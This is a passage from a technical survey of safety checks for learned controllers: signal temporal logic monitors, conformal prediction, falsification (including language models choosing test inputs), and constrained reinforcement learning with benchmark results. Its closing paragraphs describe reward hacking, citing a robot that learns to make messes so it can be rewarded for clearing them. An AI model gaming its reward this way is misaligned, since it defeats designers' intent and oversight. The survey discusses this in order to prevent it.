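The two basic lightweight techniques for physical systems are runtime monitoring, which checks a run while it happens, and falsification, which searches simulated runs for one that violates the specification.

| | Full verification | Falsification | Runtime monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A mathematical description of the controller and its surroundings | A simulator | None, or a predictor trained on recordings |
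| Coverage | Every behaviour of the model | The runs that the search tries | The run in progress |
| Expertise | Often includes finding invariants or certificates | Writing the formula and choosing what the search may vary | Writing the formula and choosing the signals |
| Timing | Before deployment | Before deployment | During operation |
| Meaning of a clean result | No behaviour of the model violates the specification | The search found no violation | This run has not violated the specification so far |

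The restricted language reduces the modelling and expertise required. A program can evaluate an STL formula on any recording, whatever produced it, so nobody has to describe the neural network mathematically. Because the analysis is partial, it covers less and supports a weaker claim when it finds no violation. If a falsifier does find a violation, that shows conclusively that the simulated system violates its specification.

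"Lightweight" is a matter of degree. The competition's proof for a quadrotor covers every starting state in a range, but only five seconds of flight. A monitor is a lightweight check on the system it watches, but the monitor itself can have a full proof. Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues (2020), in *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications*, built a compiler that turns a specification into a monitor program with enough annotations for a verifier to prove it correct. One of their examples raises an alarm if a drone's altitude is below 200 or above 600 for three readings in a row. For every specification they tried, they either obtained a proved monitor or found an error in the specification. The proof guarantees that the monitor computes the right answer from its readings and never crashes, but it does not cover how the drone flies.

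### Monitoring a run while it happens

The robustness calculation for the example car used a complete recording, but a monitor has only the part that has arrived so far. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) presents a monitor that computes the lowest and highest robustness the finished recording could still have. The monitor uses actual values for samples that have arrived, and the lowest and highest values the signal can take for later samples. It then applies the usual minimum and maximum rules to the lower and upper values separately.

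The formula □[0,5] (d ≥ 2) ∧ ◇[0,5] (v ≤ 0.1) requires the car to stay at least 2 m from the obstacle throughout the first 5 s and to come to rest at some point in that time. If the distance d ranges from 0 to 50 m and the speed v from 0 to 20 m/s, a future value of d − 2 lies between −2 and 48, and a future value of 0.1 − v lies between −19.9 and 0.1. For the run in which the car accelerates for one second and then brakes, the bounds change as follows.

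| Time (s) | d − 2 | Bounds for distance | 0.1 − v | Bounds for stopping | Bounds for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | −2 to 28 | −9.9 | −9.9 to 0.1 | −9.9 to 0.1 |
| 1 | 17 | −2 to 17 | −11.9 | −9.9 to 0.1 | −9.9 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 7.5 | −2 to 7.5 | −6.9 | −6.9 to 0.1 | −6.9 to 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 to 3 | −1.9 | −1.9 to 0.1 | −2 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −2 to 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2 to 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

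If the lower bound is above zero, the run will satisfy the formula whatever happens next. If the upper bound is below zero, the run has already violated it. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown". The monitor can confirm the stopping requirement at 4 s, when the car comes to rest, but it cannot confirm the distance requirement until 5 s. The calculation includes no physics, so it allows that a stationary car 4.6 m from the obstacle could touch it one second later.

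The monitor's lack of a physics model matters more when the car is in danger. If the car coasts at 10 m/s, the upper bound for distance falls each second from 28 to 18, 8 and then −2 at 3 s. The monitor reports a violation only at 3 s, when the car hits the obstacle. Braking at 1 s would have stopped the car 10 m short, but by the next decision, at 2 s, it was too late to keep the 2 m gap. After the crash, the upper bound can never rise, so it cannot show whether later behaviour is good or bad. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) addresses this weakness.

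Early verdicts are still useful in testing, because a simulation can stop as soon as the verdict is certain. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on industrial car models and an automatic grader for an online course. In most experiments it saved 10 to 20% of the simulation time, and the monitor itself added less than 1%. Their method also saves memory. For example, a monitor tracking the lowest value in a moving time window can discard a reading as soon as a lower one arrives.

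Memory can limit what a monitor checks. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) describes building monitors with RTLola, a language whose compiler calculates in advance how much memory a monitor needs. RTLola excludes some natural requirements, such as "the system grants every request within one second". A monitor for this would have to store the arrival time of every pending request, and there is no limit on how many may arrive. Engineers have to write an approximation instead, which can miss violations. In one of Schwenger's examples, a barometer must deliver 9 to 11 readings per second, and the monitor counts them once a second. Suppose the barometer delivers 3 and then 7 readings in the two halves of one second, and 7 and then 3 in the next. Both counts are 10, so the monitor reports no violation, even though the middle two half-seconds together contain 14 readings.

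### Predicting a violation

To give a warning in time, a monitor needs a forecast of the rest of the run. Neural networks can provide one, but a forecast that says the car will stop 2.6 m beyond its limit is of little use without some idea of the likely error. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, estimate the error with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any predictor:

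1. Train the predictor on one set of recorded runs.
2. Take K other runs, called calibration runs. Pause each at the same moment, predict the rest, and subtract the actual robustness from the predicted robustness. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate δ. Sort the K results from lowest to highest and let C be the one in position p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
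4. During operation, predict the robustness of the current run and accept the run only if the prediction is greater than C.

The method works because, if the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 positions when all the errors are sorted together. The chance that it is no greater than C is therefore at least p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest error. If C is 1.5 m and the predicted margin is 2.6 m, the monitor can give 1.1 m as a lower bound on the true margin, and such bounds are right at least 95% of the time. A bad predictor makes C large, so the monitor raises many false alarms, but the bound remains valid.

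Lindemann and colleagues tested this monitor on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They used 1,520 flights for training and 5,680 for calibration. With δ = 0.05, the error stayed within C in 96 of 100 further flights, and the monitor accepted no flight that violated the requirement. They also tested two learned controllers that steer a car around a long bend in a driving simulator, with 200 calibration runs for each. The error stayed within C in 95 of 100 runs for both controllers. For one of them, the monitor accepted one run in which the car strayed too far from the centre of its lane.

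Lindemann and colleagues also describe a variant that bounds the predicted state at every future step and then finds the lowest robustness within those bounds. This shows which part of a formula is at risk, but it requires far more data because it divides the tolerated error among all the steps. With δ = 0.05 and 200 future steps, each step gets 0.00025, and a finite bound requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the basic method. The aircraft study had enough runs for the variant, but the driving study did not.

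The 95% is an average over all runs, and the errors may be concentrated in the runs that matter most. Suppose 4% of a car's journeys are on ice, where it always crashes, and the predictor forecasts a safe stop every time. If the forecasts are accurate on dry roads, the monitor can meet its 95% guarantee without ever warning of a crash.

The calibration runs must also be independent and come from the same distribution as the runs in operation. Further training of a learned controller can easily break this condition, because each update changes how the controller drives and makes the old calibration runs unrepresentative. Moving the controller to a new city can also break it. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles limited changes by enlarging C, but this requires assuming a maximum difference between the old and new distributions.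 Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, study a related problem, learning STL formulas from data. They give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble deployment, which requires some deployment data and a good estimate of how the two distributions differ.

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, applied conformal prediction to a reinforcement learning policy that controls the airspeed of a simulated F-16. Their system predicts the effect of each throttle command and chooses another command if the worst case would violate an STL formula. They calibrated it in normal conditions and tested it with changed aerodynamics, sensor noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed. In the hardest setting, the policy alone met its requirement in 12 of 20 runs.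 A simpler version that only limited how fast the throttle could move succeeded in 15, and the conformal version in 19.

The improvement from 12 to 19 is probably real, but 20 runs are too few to show that the conformal version is better than the simple limit. Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift. But the hard test differs from the calibration conditions, so the standard guarantee doesn't apply to it. They also set δ to 0.30, which allows the bound on a single prediction to fail 30% of the time even in normal conditions.

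### Searching for failures by minimizing robustness

A falsifier looks for trouble before deployment. It picks a starting state and inputs, simulates the run, computes its robustness and uses the result to decide what to try next. In symbols, it tries to solve

minimize ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) over x₀ and u

where M is the simulator, x₀ the starting state, u the input signal over time, and ρ the robustness of formula φ on the resulting run. Any run with a negative value is a counterexample.

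Suppose the example car's controller always accelerates for one second and then brakes to a stop, and the falsifier may vary the starting distance and speed.

| Attempt | Starting distance (m) | Starting speed (m/s) | Robustness of "always distance at least 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 32 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 9 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 30 | 11 | −0.9 |

A pass-or-fail test would return three passes and no information about what to try next. The robustness values show that a longer distance and a lower speed both make the run safer, so the falsifier raises the speed and finds a violation. Engineers have to choose the range of starting states carefully. If it includes a car 20 m away at 15 m/s, the falsifier will soon return that case, even though no controller could avoid a violation there.

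The search is harder if the formula also requires the car to stop within 5 s. Because the stopping score is capped at 0.1, the first three attempts would get the same value, leaving no direction for the search. Here the engineers can search for violations of each requirement separately, since a run that violates either one violates the conjunction. For more complicated formulas, the tool ForeSee selects which parts to score numerically and treats the others as true or false.

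Even without this problem, the nested minimums and maximums give robustness sharp corners and many local minimums, so most falsifiers use search methods that need no derivatives. A standard test problem is a car with an automatic transmission that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The falsifier chooses the throttle position at seven moments and the brake pressure at three, and the simulator interpolates between them. One input that eases off the throttle late reaches 119.6 and has a robustness of about 0.4, while full throttle throughout reaches 120.2 and has a robustness of about −0.2.

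A person who knows what a throttle does would try full throttle first. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the same knowledge in language models to choose test inputs. The program gives a model the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of up to ten previous attempts, including the moment that determined the robustness. The model replies with the next input to simulate.

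In a comparison with the best tools from the 2025 falsification competition, this method ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 specifications, with ten runs for each. It had only 100 simulations per run, while the other tools had 1,500. For six specifications, it found a violation in the first simulation of every run. Meaningful names were a large part of the reason. With a smaller model, the program needed an average of 25.2 simulations to break the speed limit when the prompt listed the inputs only by number, and 1.4 when the prompt gave their names and the formula.

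The results for neural network controllers were much less consistent. The method broke one specification at the first attempt in all ten runs. On another it succeeded in only one run of ten, whereas random sampling succeeded in all ten, with 38.6 simulations on average. It never broke the other two, though FReaK, a competition tool that builds a simplified model of the system and searches that model, broke both every time. Knowing what a throttle does may be little help when the fault lies in how a network responds to particular numbers. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used gpt-5-mini, a small model by the standards of late 2026. Larger models did better in their comparison, so these results may understate what current models can do. The method is also slow, at about 82 seconds per attempt on the transmission problem, so it suits systems that are slow to simulate.

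### Combining a model built from data with falsification

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) combine falsification with model checking, which explores every path through a finite model. They group similar states from recordings of a trained policy into a small graph and estimate the probability of moving between groups. They then use a learned risk estimate to label each group safe or unsafe. Finally, the model checker Storm calculates whether the policy's probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe group meets a required minimum.

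Even if Storm finds no violation, the policy may be unsafe, because the recordings may not include the dangerous situations. A falsifier therefore runs the policy from the riskiest recorded states. Five networks trained on the recordings indicate how familiar each situation is. Where their outputs differ, the recordings probably contain few similar situations. If a situation is too familiar, the falsifier alters the state to make it less familiar.

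Le and colleagues tested policies for simulated insulin dosing and for two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The navigation policies had to reach a goal without collisions, and the dosing policy had to keep a patient's glucose between 65 and 105 mg/dL over 24 hours. With up to 100 simulated episodes per task, the falsifier reported 94 violations in Maze and 86 in Navigation2, more than either of two rival search methods. Storm found between 5 and 11 per task. In the dosing task, a rival called DRLFuzz reported the most violations, 100, but they were much closer to situations already in the recordings.

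The algorithm records a violation when the learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold, not when a collision happens, so errors in the estimate affect these counts. The altered states may also include some that the system would never enter in practice. The graph describes the policy only roughly. Its groups matched the policy's choice of action in about 83% of cases in Navigation2, 51% in Maze and 37% in the dosing task.

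Le and colleagues added a fallback policy that takes over when the estimated risk of an action is too high. With the fallback in place, the model checker Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the falsifier still reported 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. The fallback had removed only about a third of the violations, but anyone relying on Storm alone would have concluded that it had solved the problem. Le and colleagues did not test the fallback on insulin dosing, where harm can develop slowly over many doses.

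### What a search without failures can establish

The standard objection to these methods is that finding no failure proves nothing, and Manganaris and colleagues note that falsification gives no guarantee. Jackson and Wing anticipated the objection and replied that the worse fault of ordinary testing is missing errors that exist. A model checker that checks an enormous number of states, they argued, finds errors much more reliably than tests that sample a few. Their argument is good for a finite model but weaker for a continuous system, because a falsifier tries only a few hundred of infinitely many possible runs.

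Engineers can get a stronger answer by choosing the test runs at random from the conditions they expect in operation, an approach called statistical model checking. If n independent runs produce no violation, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation in a run is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That is about 1% for 300 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. The calculation doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it applies to a neural network of any size. To show that failures are very rare, however, engineers still need millions of hours without one.

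The falsifier's runs don't count toward n, because it chooses each one based on earlier results. It may run 300 simulations near one local minimum and never test the region where the controller fails. Engineers who want to find failures and also estimate their frequency therefore need a separate set of random runs.

If the possible scenarios form a finite list, it may be feasible to simulate all of them. *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nazaria, 2018) describes a method that does this for combinations of disturbances such as sensor failures. It took 27 hours on 64 eight-core machines, compared with more than 200 days for simulating the scenarios one after another. While it runs, the method reports an omission probability, the chance that a failure remains among the scenarios it has not yet simulated. If one scenario on the list fails and the order is random,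 there is a 10% chance that the method hasn't reached it after 90% of the list. With two failing scenarios, the chance of having missed both is about 1%. At the end of the list the probability is zero, and the simulated system is fully verified for those scenarios.

Le and colleagues make a more ambitious claim, that their combined method misses an existing violation with probability at most δ. Their theorem assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts from a state already marked as high-risk, and that the learned risk estimate is accurate to within a fixed error everywhere. It also assumes that the networks recognize unfamiliar situations except with probability δ. To check these assumptions, engineers would need to know a great deal about the unsafe runs that the method is meant to find. The 3/n bound is weaker, but its main assumption, that the test conditions represent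 operating conditions, is easier to examine.

All of these figures describe one fixed policy, so engineers have to repeat the tests after each policy update. This isn't necessary for a basic monitor, because it evaluates the run in progress regardless of which version produced it.

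## Safe reinforcement learning through limits on expected cost

Monitors and falsifiers examine a controller that training has already produced. Most research on safe reinforcement learning changes the training itself, so that the learner seeks reward while keeping harm below a set limit. The standard statement of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d to an ordinary MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

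maximize J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where π is the policy and E means the average over the runs it produces. A system can have several costs, each with its own limit. For the example car, c could be 1 when the car hits the obstacle and 0 otherwise. Apart from the discounting, J_c is then the probability of a crash.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train on a CMDP is to charge the learner a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost. The price changes as training goes on:

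1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Adjust the policy to increase its expected penalized reward, r − λc.
3. Estimate the expected cost J_c from the recorded episodes.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + β(J_c − d)), where β sets the size of the change.
5. Repeat from step 1.

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the expected cost exceeds the limit and falls while it is below the limit. Suppose the car can drive in only two ways. Fast driving earns an average reward of 10 and crashes in 5% of episodes, while careful driving earns 8 and crashes in 1%. Each crash has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.02, β is 500, and there is no discounting. In each round the learner picks the style with the higher penalized reward, or careful driving if the two are equal.

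| Round | λ | Fast driving, penalized | Careful driving, penalized | Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | Fast | 0.05 |
| 2 | 15 | 9.25 | 7.85 | Fast | 0.05 |
| 3 | 30 | 8.5 | 7.7 | Fast | 0.05 |
| 4 | 45 | 7.75 | 7.55 | Fast | 0.05 |
| 5 | 60 | 7 | 7.4 | Careful | 0.01 |
| 6 | 55 | 7.25 | 7.45 | Careful | 0.01 |
| 7 | 50 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Careful | 0.01 |
| 8 | 45 | 7.75 | 7.55 | Fast | 0.05 |

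The car exceeds the limit in each of the first four rounds because the penalty starts too low. After that it drives fast in every fourth round, so its average cost is exactly 0.02. Real learners change their policies gradually and have many more options, but they oscillate too. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it compares have difficulty finding a consistently safe policy because they oscillate near the limit.

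Altman proved that the optimal policy in a CMDP may have to choose at random. In this example, it drives fast in a random quarter of episodes, earns 8.5 on average, and crashes in 2% of episodes. Always driving carefully would halve the crash rate but earn only 8, so it is worse by the CMDP's criterion. Whenever more risk brings more reward, the optimal policy crashes as often as the limit allows.

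### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. It predicts the effect of an update with the advantage function A(s, a), the change in expected future reward if the car takes action a in state s and then returns to its current policy. A_c is the same quantity for cost. At each update, CPO looks for the policy π that maximizes the average of A(s, a), subject to

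J_c(πₖ) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and to a limit δ on how far π may differ from the current policy πₖ. The states in these averages come from runs of πₖ, and the actions come from π. The difference between policies is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Small updates matter because the prediction uses the states that the old policy visits, and a very different policy would visit others.

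Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy satisfies

J_c(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. Kushwaha and colleagues describe this guarantee as keeping training safe, but typical numbers make it very weak. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, the total cost can never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound rules out nothing unless ε is below about 0.0007. A single state in which the new policy is 0.1% more likely to crash is enough to make it useless.

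CPO also has to estimate costs from a limited number of runs. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) warns that approximation and sampling errors can harm CPO's overall performance, and that it requires more computation than the Lagrangian method. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists no safety guarantee for CPO, during or after training, in its table of published algorithms' theoretical guarantees.

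### Why most researchers use expected cost

These methods require very little prior knowledge. The engineer has to supply a numerical cost after each step, but not a formula for the physics, an invariant or a list of unsafe actions. The methods therefore work on systems far too large for the verification tools, whose largest benchmark has 12 inputs. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a humanoid with 376 inputs and 17 actuators in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots.

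The methods also suit training in simulation, which has become very fast. CRAX runs on graphics processors and reaches about a million steps per second on its simpler tasks. At that speed, engineers could run three million episodes of 1,000 steps each in 50 minutes. If none of them contained a crash, engineers could use the 3/n rule from statistical model checking to conclude with 95% confidence that the crash rate in the simulator is below one in a million.

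A limit is also easier to choose than a penalty. With a fixed penalty, the engineer has to guess how many points to deduct for a collision, then train a policy to find out how often it collides. With the Lagrangian method, the engineer sets the acceptable amount of cost and the algorithm finds the penalty. When Tomilin and colleagues changed the limit from 25 to 15 or 35, the Lagrangian method adapted on every task. Earlier researchers complained that the method needed careful tuning, but in CRAX its cost stayed close to the limit across most settings.

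Some harms add up over time. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. A limit on total energy use suits this case better than a limit at each moment. Other risks cannot be brought to zero. A pedestrian may step into the road too late for any car to stop, so a car could only be sure of obeying a rule against all collisions by not driving.

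### What an average permits

A car that crashes once in 100 episodes has an expected cost of 0.01 and meets a limit of 0.02. If a company runs 1,000 such cars on ten trips a day each, it can expect 100 crashes a day. The company could set a much lower limit, but crashes would then be so rare that most training batches would contain none, leaving the learner little information about how to avoid them.

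Discounting makes the limit weaker still. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. Discounting makes sense for reward when a designer wants results soon, but a late crash does as much damage as an early one. The effect also depends on how often the controller acts. Step 100 comes after 100 seconds for the example car, but after two seconds for the cart in the verification competition, whose controller acts every 0.02 s. At that rate, a policy that crashes 7.8 seconds into every episode has a discounted cost of just under 0.02 and meets the limit.

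Engineers can avoid this by using episodes of fixed length and setting the cost's discount factor to 1. If every unsafe step costs 1 and every other step costs 0, the expected cost is then the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. This number is at least as large as the probability that an episode contains a violation, because every episode with a violation has at least one unsafe step. A limit of 0.02 therefore ensures that at most 2% of episodes contain a violation. Tomilin and colleagues report undiscounted costs for this kind of episode, although they define the problem with discounting.

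Even without discounting, the expected cost may not show how harm is spread across episodes. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds the car spends less than 2 m from the obstacle. A policy that spends one second too close in every episode has the same expected cost as one that spends 100 seconds too close in one episode out of 100 and none in the others.

### Stricter limits

Researchers have proposed many other forms of constraint. The table applies six of them to the car that crashes once in 100 episodes, with a cost of 1 for a crash and no discounting.

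| Form of limit | Condition | Does the car meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ 0.02 | Yes |
| Probability of exceeding a budget of 0 | P(Σₜ cₜ > 0) ≤ 0.02 | Yes |
| Expected cost in the worst 5% of episodes | Conditional value at risk ≤ 0.02 | No, because one crash in the five worst episodes gives 0.2 |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ 0.02 for every t | Yes |
| Almost-sure budget | P(Σₜ cₜ ≤ 0.02) = 1 | No |
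| Almost-sure limit at each step | P(cₜ ≤ 0.02) = 1 for every t | No |

"Almost sure" means with probability 1. A limit at each step may be a limit on an average, so it is not necessarily strict. If the car has a 2% chance of crashing at each of 50 steps, it meets the fourth condition but may crash in every episode.

The almost-sure limit at each step is the closest to what a physical system needs. An example is "always keep at least 2 m away". *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) uses a Mars rover as its motivating case, where safety "on average" is no use because a single violation can end the mission.

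A CMDP can express it exactly. Sun, Kim and How (2020), in *FISAR*, replace the per-step limit with a sum of indicators, which for the car is

Σₜ 1[dₜ < 2] ≤ 0

Here dₜ is the distance at step t, and 1[dₜ < 2] equals 1 if the car is too close and 0 if it isn't. The terms cannot be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Its expected value is zero only if violations have probability zero. The episode must have a finite length, and the discount factor must be 1. The usual criticism that a CMDP cannot state a hard safety limit is therefore wrong. The difficulty is in learning from such a limit, for several reasons:

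- The indicator is 0 both at 2.1 m and at 20 m. Once a batch contains no violations, the learner gets no information about how close it came to one. Robustness would tell it, but the sum of indicators discards the margin.
- The price λ can only go up. With a limit of zero, J_c − d is never negative, so every violation raises the price and nothing lowers it. Gu and colleagues warn that a limit of zero can lead to very poor reward.
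- Many learners explore by adding random noise to their actions. If some sequence of noisy actions leads to a collision, the probability of a violation is small but never zero.
- The mistake comes before the violation. Like the basic STL monitor, the indicator doesn't react until the car has come too close, when braking can no longer help.

One response is to vary the penalty weight on cost, called the multiplier, from state to state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to supply these multipliers for a limit that applies at every time step. Another method, Sauté RL, gives the policy its remaining cost budget as an input so that it can act more cautiously as the budget runs out. This turns an almost-sure limit on total cost into a limit at each step. However, setting a stricter limit doesn't guarantee that the trained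 policy will meet it. In CRAX, the version of Sauté RL kept even its average cost within the limit in only a quarter of the tests.

All these limits apply to the policy that training should produce, so they don't stop the learner from exceeding them during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes a relaxed setting, where the learned policy may exceed the limit slightly, from a strict one, where it must have zero constraint violation. Such terms in theoretical papers can mislead, because "violation" in a CMDP means an expected cost above the limit. A car with an allowance of 0.02 can therefore have zero violation and still crash.

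Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues guarantee safety during training with high probability, but they need assumptions that a basic Lagrangian method doesn't. Their algorithm, MASE, must estimate the cost of each action with a reliable bound on the error, and it takes only actions that stay within the limit even if the error is as large as the bound allows. If no such action exists, it performs an emergency stop that returns the system to its starting state. A laboratory robot may have such a stop, but a car at 15 m/s or an aircraft in flight does not.

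### Violations during and after training

CRAX gives the most detailed recent comparison. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe reinforcement learning methods and PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The robots' tasks included reaching targets among obstacles, walking below a speed limit and keeping certain feet off the ground. They trained each method ten times per task, for 500 million steps each time, and called a policy safe if its average cost over 128 episodes was below 25.

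| Method | Treatment of cost | Share of the 24 tests that it ended safe | Tests in which it earned the most reward while safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the price λ | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts λ with a feedback controller that damps oscillation | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the inputs | 25% | 1 |
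| P3O | Increases a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits the expected cost and the size of each update | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian, one of the oldest and simplest of these methods, was the most reliable at meeting the limit, but it often earned little reward and was the best safe method in only two tests. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, similarly found no algorithm that was always best at both reward and safety.

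"Safe" here means staying within the cost limit, which still allows some violations. If a task assigns a cost of 1 to each step in which a restricted foot touches the ground, a robot can break the rule 24 times in every episode and still count as safe. Some of the tests are also too easy to be informative. In two of the eight tasks at the lowest difficulty, even plain PPO finished within the limit, so a method could pass them without doing anything about safety.

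Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the limit during training, which a table of final costs would not show. In the task where a humanoid must walk below a speed limit, all four were within the limit by the end of training, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout, and FOCOPS barely learned to do the task. P3O, the method with the most wins overall, exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 over training, which is more than the limit itself. In two of the navigation tasks, all four methods exceeded the limit noticeably. PPO-PID exceeded the limit by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either of them exceeded it, which suggests that damping the Lagrange multiplier works as intended.

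Other recent experiments also show that methods that learn faster often commit more violations during training. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found CPO cautious early in training and slow to gain reward. Its own methods, which deliberately allow more exploration of forbidden regions at the start, improved faster and reduced cost mainly towards the end. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), plain PPO violated its constraints in 4.6% of training episodes, compared with 4.0% for a method that tries to avoid irreversible actions. A third method, which used predictions from a model to abort dangerous episodes, had no violations but lost the advantage of not needing a model.

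The overshoot matters little when training in simulation, but it matters a great deal for the cooling plants and contact tasks that have no good simulator. The methods also struggled to learn from camera images. On five of the eight CRAX tasks, none learned a useful policy from images, with or without a cost limit. On the other three, the safe methods lost reward and didn't reliably meet the limit. The claim that these methods suit large networks is therefore well supported for robots with hundreds of measured inputs, but not yet for vision.

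### What the surveys and benchmarks leave out

The paper by Kushwaha and colleagues, the paper by Wachi, Shen and Sui, and the CRAX benchmark represent mainstream research well. The table compares the three on five demands of physical systems.

| Demand | Survey by Kushwaha and colleagues | Survey by Wachi, Shen and Sui | CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements about order and timing | Lists temporal logic as one of five kinds of specification, then mostly assumes expected cost | One paragraph mentions formal languages and leaves them outside the framework | None of the five types of constraint |
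| Deadlines | No discussion | No discussion | None |
| Time between commands | No discussion | Counts time in steps, without relating them to seconds | Fixed for each robot, between 0.008 and 0.05 s |
| Changes in the plant | An open problem, mainly for groups of learners | Limits may change over time, but the dynamics do not | Difficulty changes the obstacles and limits, not the robot's physics |
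| Checks while the system runs | A short section on shields and human intervention | Mentions shielding and lists some methods that correct actions | None of the seven safe methods |

These gaps are mostly in what researchers study, not in what a CMDP can express. Wachi, Shen and Sui include limits that change from step to step. A speed limit that drops to 0.1 m/s at step 5 would require the example car to be at rest after five seconds. Researchers can also derive costs from temporal logic by adding a memory of past events to the state. But CRAX's constraints concern collisions, speed, height, contact and boundaries at a single moment, so a method can do well on CRAX without ever meeting a deadline.

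*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) covers sensor errors, weak actuators and altered dynamics, but under "robustness", which it treats separately from safety. A robust MDP replaces the single transition function P with a set of possible ones and maximizes the reward under the worst of them. In a physical system, robustness and safety are hard to separate. Suppose the example car has learned to start braking 13 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. With brakes that deliver 5 m/s², it stops 3 m away and its cost is zero. If the brakes wear until they deliver 4 m/s², it stops 0.5 m away and violates the 2 m limit every time. The cost measured in training did not reflect this risk, because it was an average over runs with good brakes.

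Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define safe reinforcement learning more broadly than the other surveys and require a way for people to intervene, which a cost limit alone does not provide. The multiplier λ is used only during training, and the deployed policy is an ordinary network that sends its commands directly to the brakes.

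## Training a controller on its formal specification

An engineer who sets a limit on expected cost still has to turn each requirement into numbers by choosing a reward and a cost for every step. Some researchers argue that the engineer should instead write the requirement once, as a temporal logic formula, and let a program derive the training signal from it. The same formula can then be used for training, testing and monitoring. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lists "rewards with formal semantics" as a way to avoid reward hacking, where a learner earns a high reward through behaviour that the designer did not intend.

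*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) gives the example of an office robot that earns a reward each time it clears up a mess. The robot may learn to make messes just to clear them up. A formula requiring the office to become clean and stay clean removes this incentive, because clearing up a second mess adds nothing to the score.

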